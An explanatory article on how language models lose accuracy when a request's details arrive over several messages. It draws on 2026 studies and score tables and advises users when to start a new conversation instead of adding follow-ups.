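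| Task | GPT-5.1, one message | GPT-5.1, three messages | GPT-5.5, one message | GPT-5.5, three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Database queries | 72% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Web research | 49% | 45% | 65% | 46% |
| Programming | 72% | 50% | 86% | 80% |

Giving details gradually did little harm in mathematics, but it lowered GPT-5.5's score in web research by 19 points. The tests used between 50 and 200 problems per task, so small differences may be due to chance. They also had fewer additions than many of the 2025 conversations, so they don't prove that the newer models handle long conversations better.

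Changing the task lowered scores more than adding details did. When the user switched tasks twice, GPT-5.5's score fell to 87.5% in mathematics and from 80% to 65% on database queries. Restating the user's current request in every message raised the database score to 75%.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models that searched a collection of documents before answering factual questions. When the facts arrived over several messages and each search used all of the user's messages so far, scores fell by 11.7% and the gap between a model's good and bad runs grew by 47%. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7 points on average, while OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, lost 5.4.

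Rewording the question as a list of clues lowered scores by about 5.8 points on average across the seven search methods. Spreading those clues over several messages then raised scores by about 0.6 points. The rewording made relevant documents harder to find, and repeated searches recovered some of them. The models also had several chances to answer, and only the best attempt counted. Without search, rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points, and spreading the clues lowered them by another 1.5.

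This study therefore gives less support to the idea that conversation itself is the main problem. However, even when models had found all the necessary documents in both kinds of conversation, they scored 11.6 points lower when the facts were spread out. Models sometimes found the evidence but failed to combine it correctly.

Follow-ups can also undo earlier work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised their programs over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked stopped working, and later turns rarely fixed it. The study tested only programming, but a revised interview plan might similarly gain an evening of practice and lose its word limit.

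Developers can reduce these losses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes them to a gap between what users express and how models interpret it, and proposes a second model that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trains the assistant, and recovers 75% to 100% of the loss on mathematics problems. After this training, however, the smallest model tested gave worse answers when the full request came in a single message.

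### Following up or starting again

Suppose the pharmacy technician types "How should I prepare for a job interview?" and gets a general list. In three follow-ups, the technician names the position, gives the deadline, and mentions having trouble with questions about errors. The model may keep the general list and add a paragraph about pharmacies, even though the new facts call for a different plan.

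The alternative is to open a new conversation and put the question and all these details in one message.

GPT-4o did much better with a list of facts in a new conversation than with a recap at the end of an old one, which is a reason to start again. The advantage may be small with newer models, but rewriting a short request takes under a minute.

Follow-ups still help users find out what to include. The technician might not think to mention the deadline until the model suggests a month of practice. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends asking the model to summarize everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with that summary. The technician should first check the summary and delete anything the model assumed.

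A follow-up that only says "be more specific" adds no facts. The experiments on gradual detail don't test such a request, but the invented claims in the résumé study suggest that the model may respond by making up details. It would be safer to ask "Which fact about me would change this advice most?" and then supply that fact.

Users don't need to start again for every addition. When GPT-4o was given a document to translate two sentences at a time, its scores did not fall, because new sentences didn't change the translation of the earlier ones. If the technician is happy with the plan and wants two more practice questions, a follow-up should be fine.
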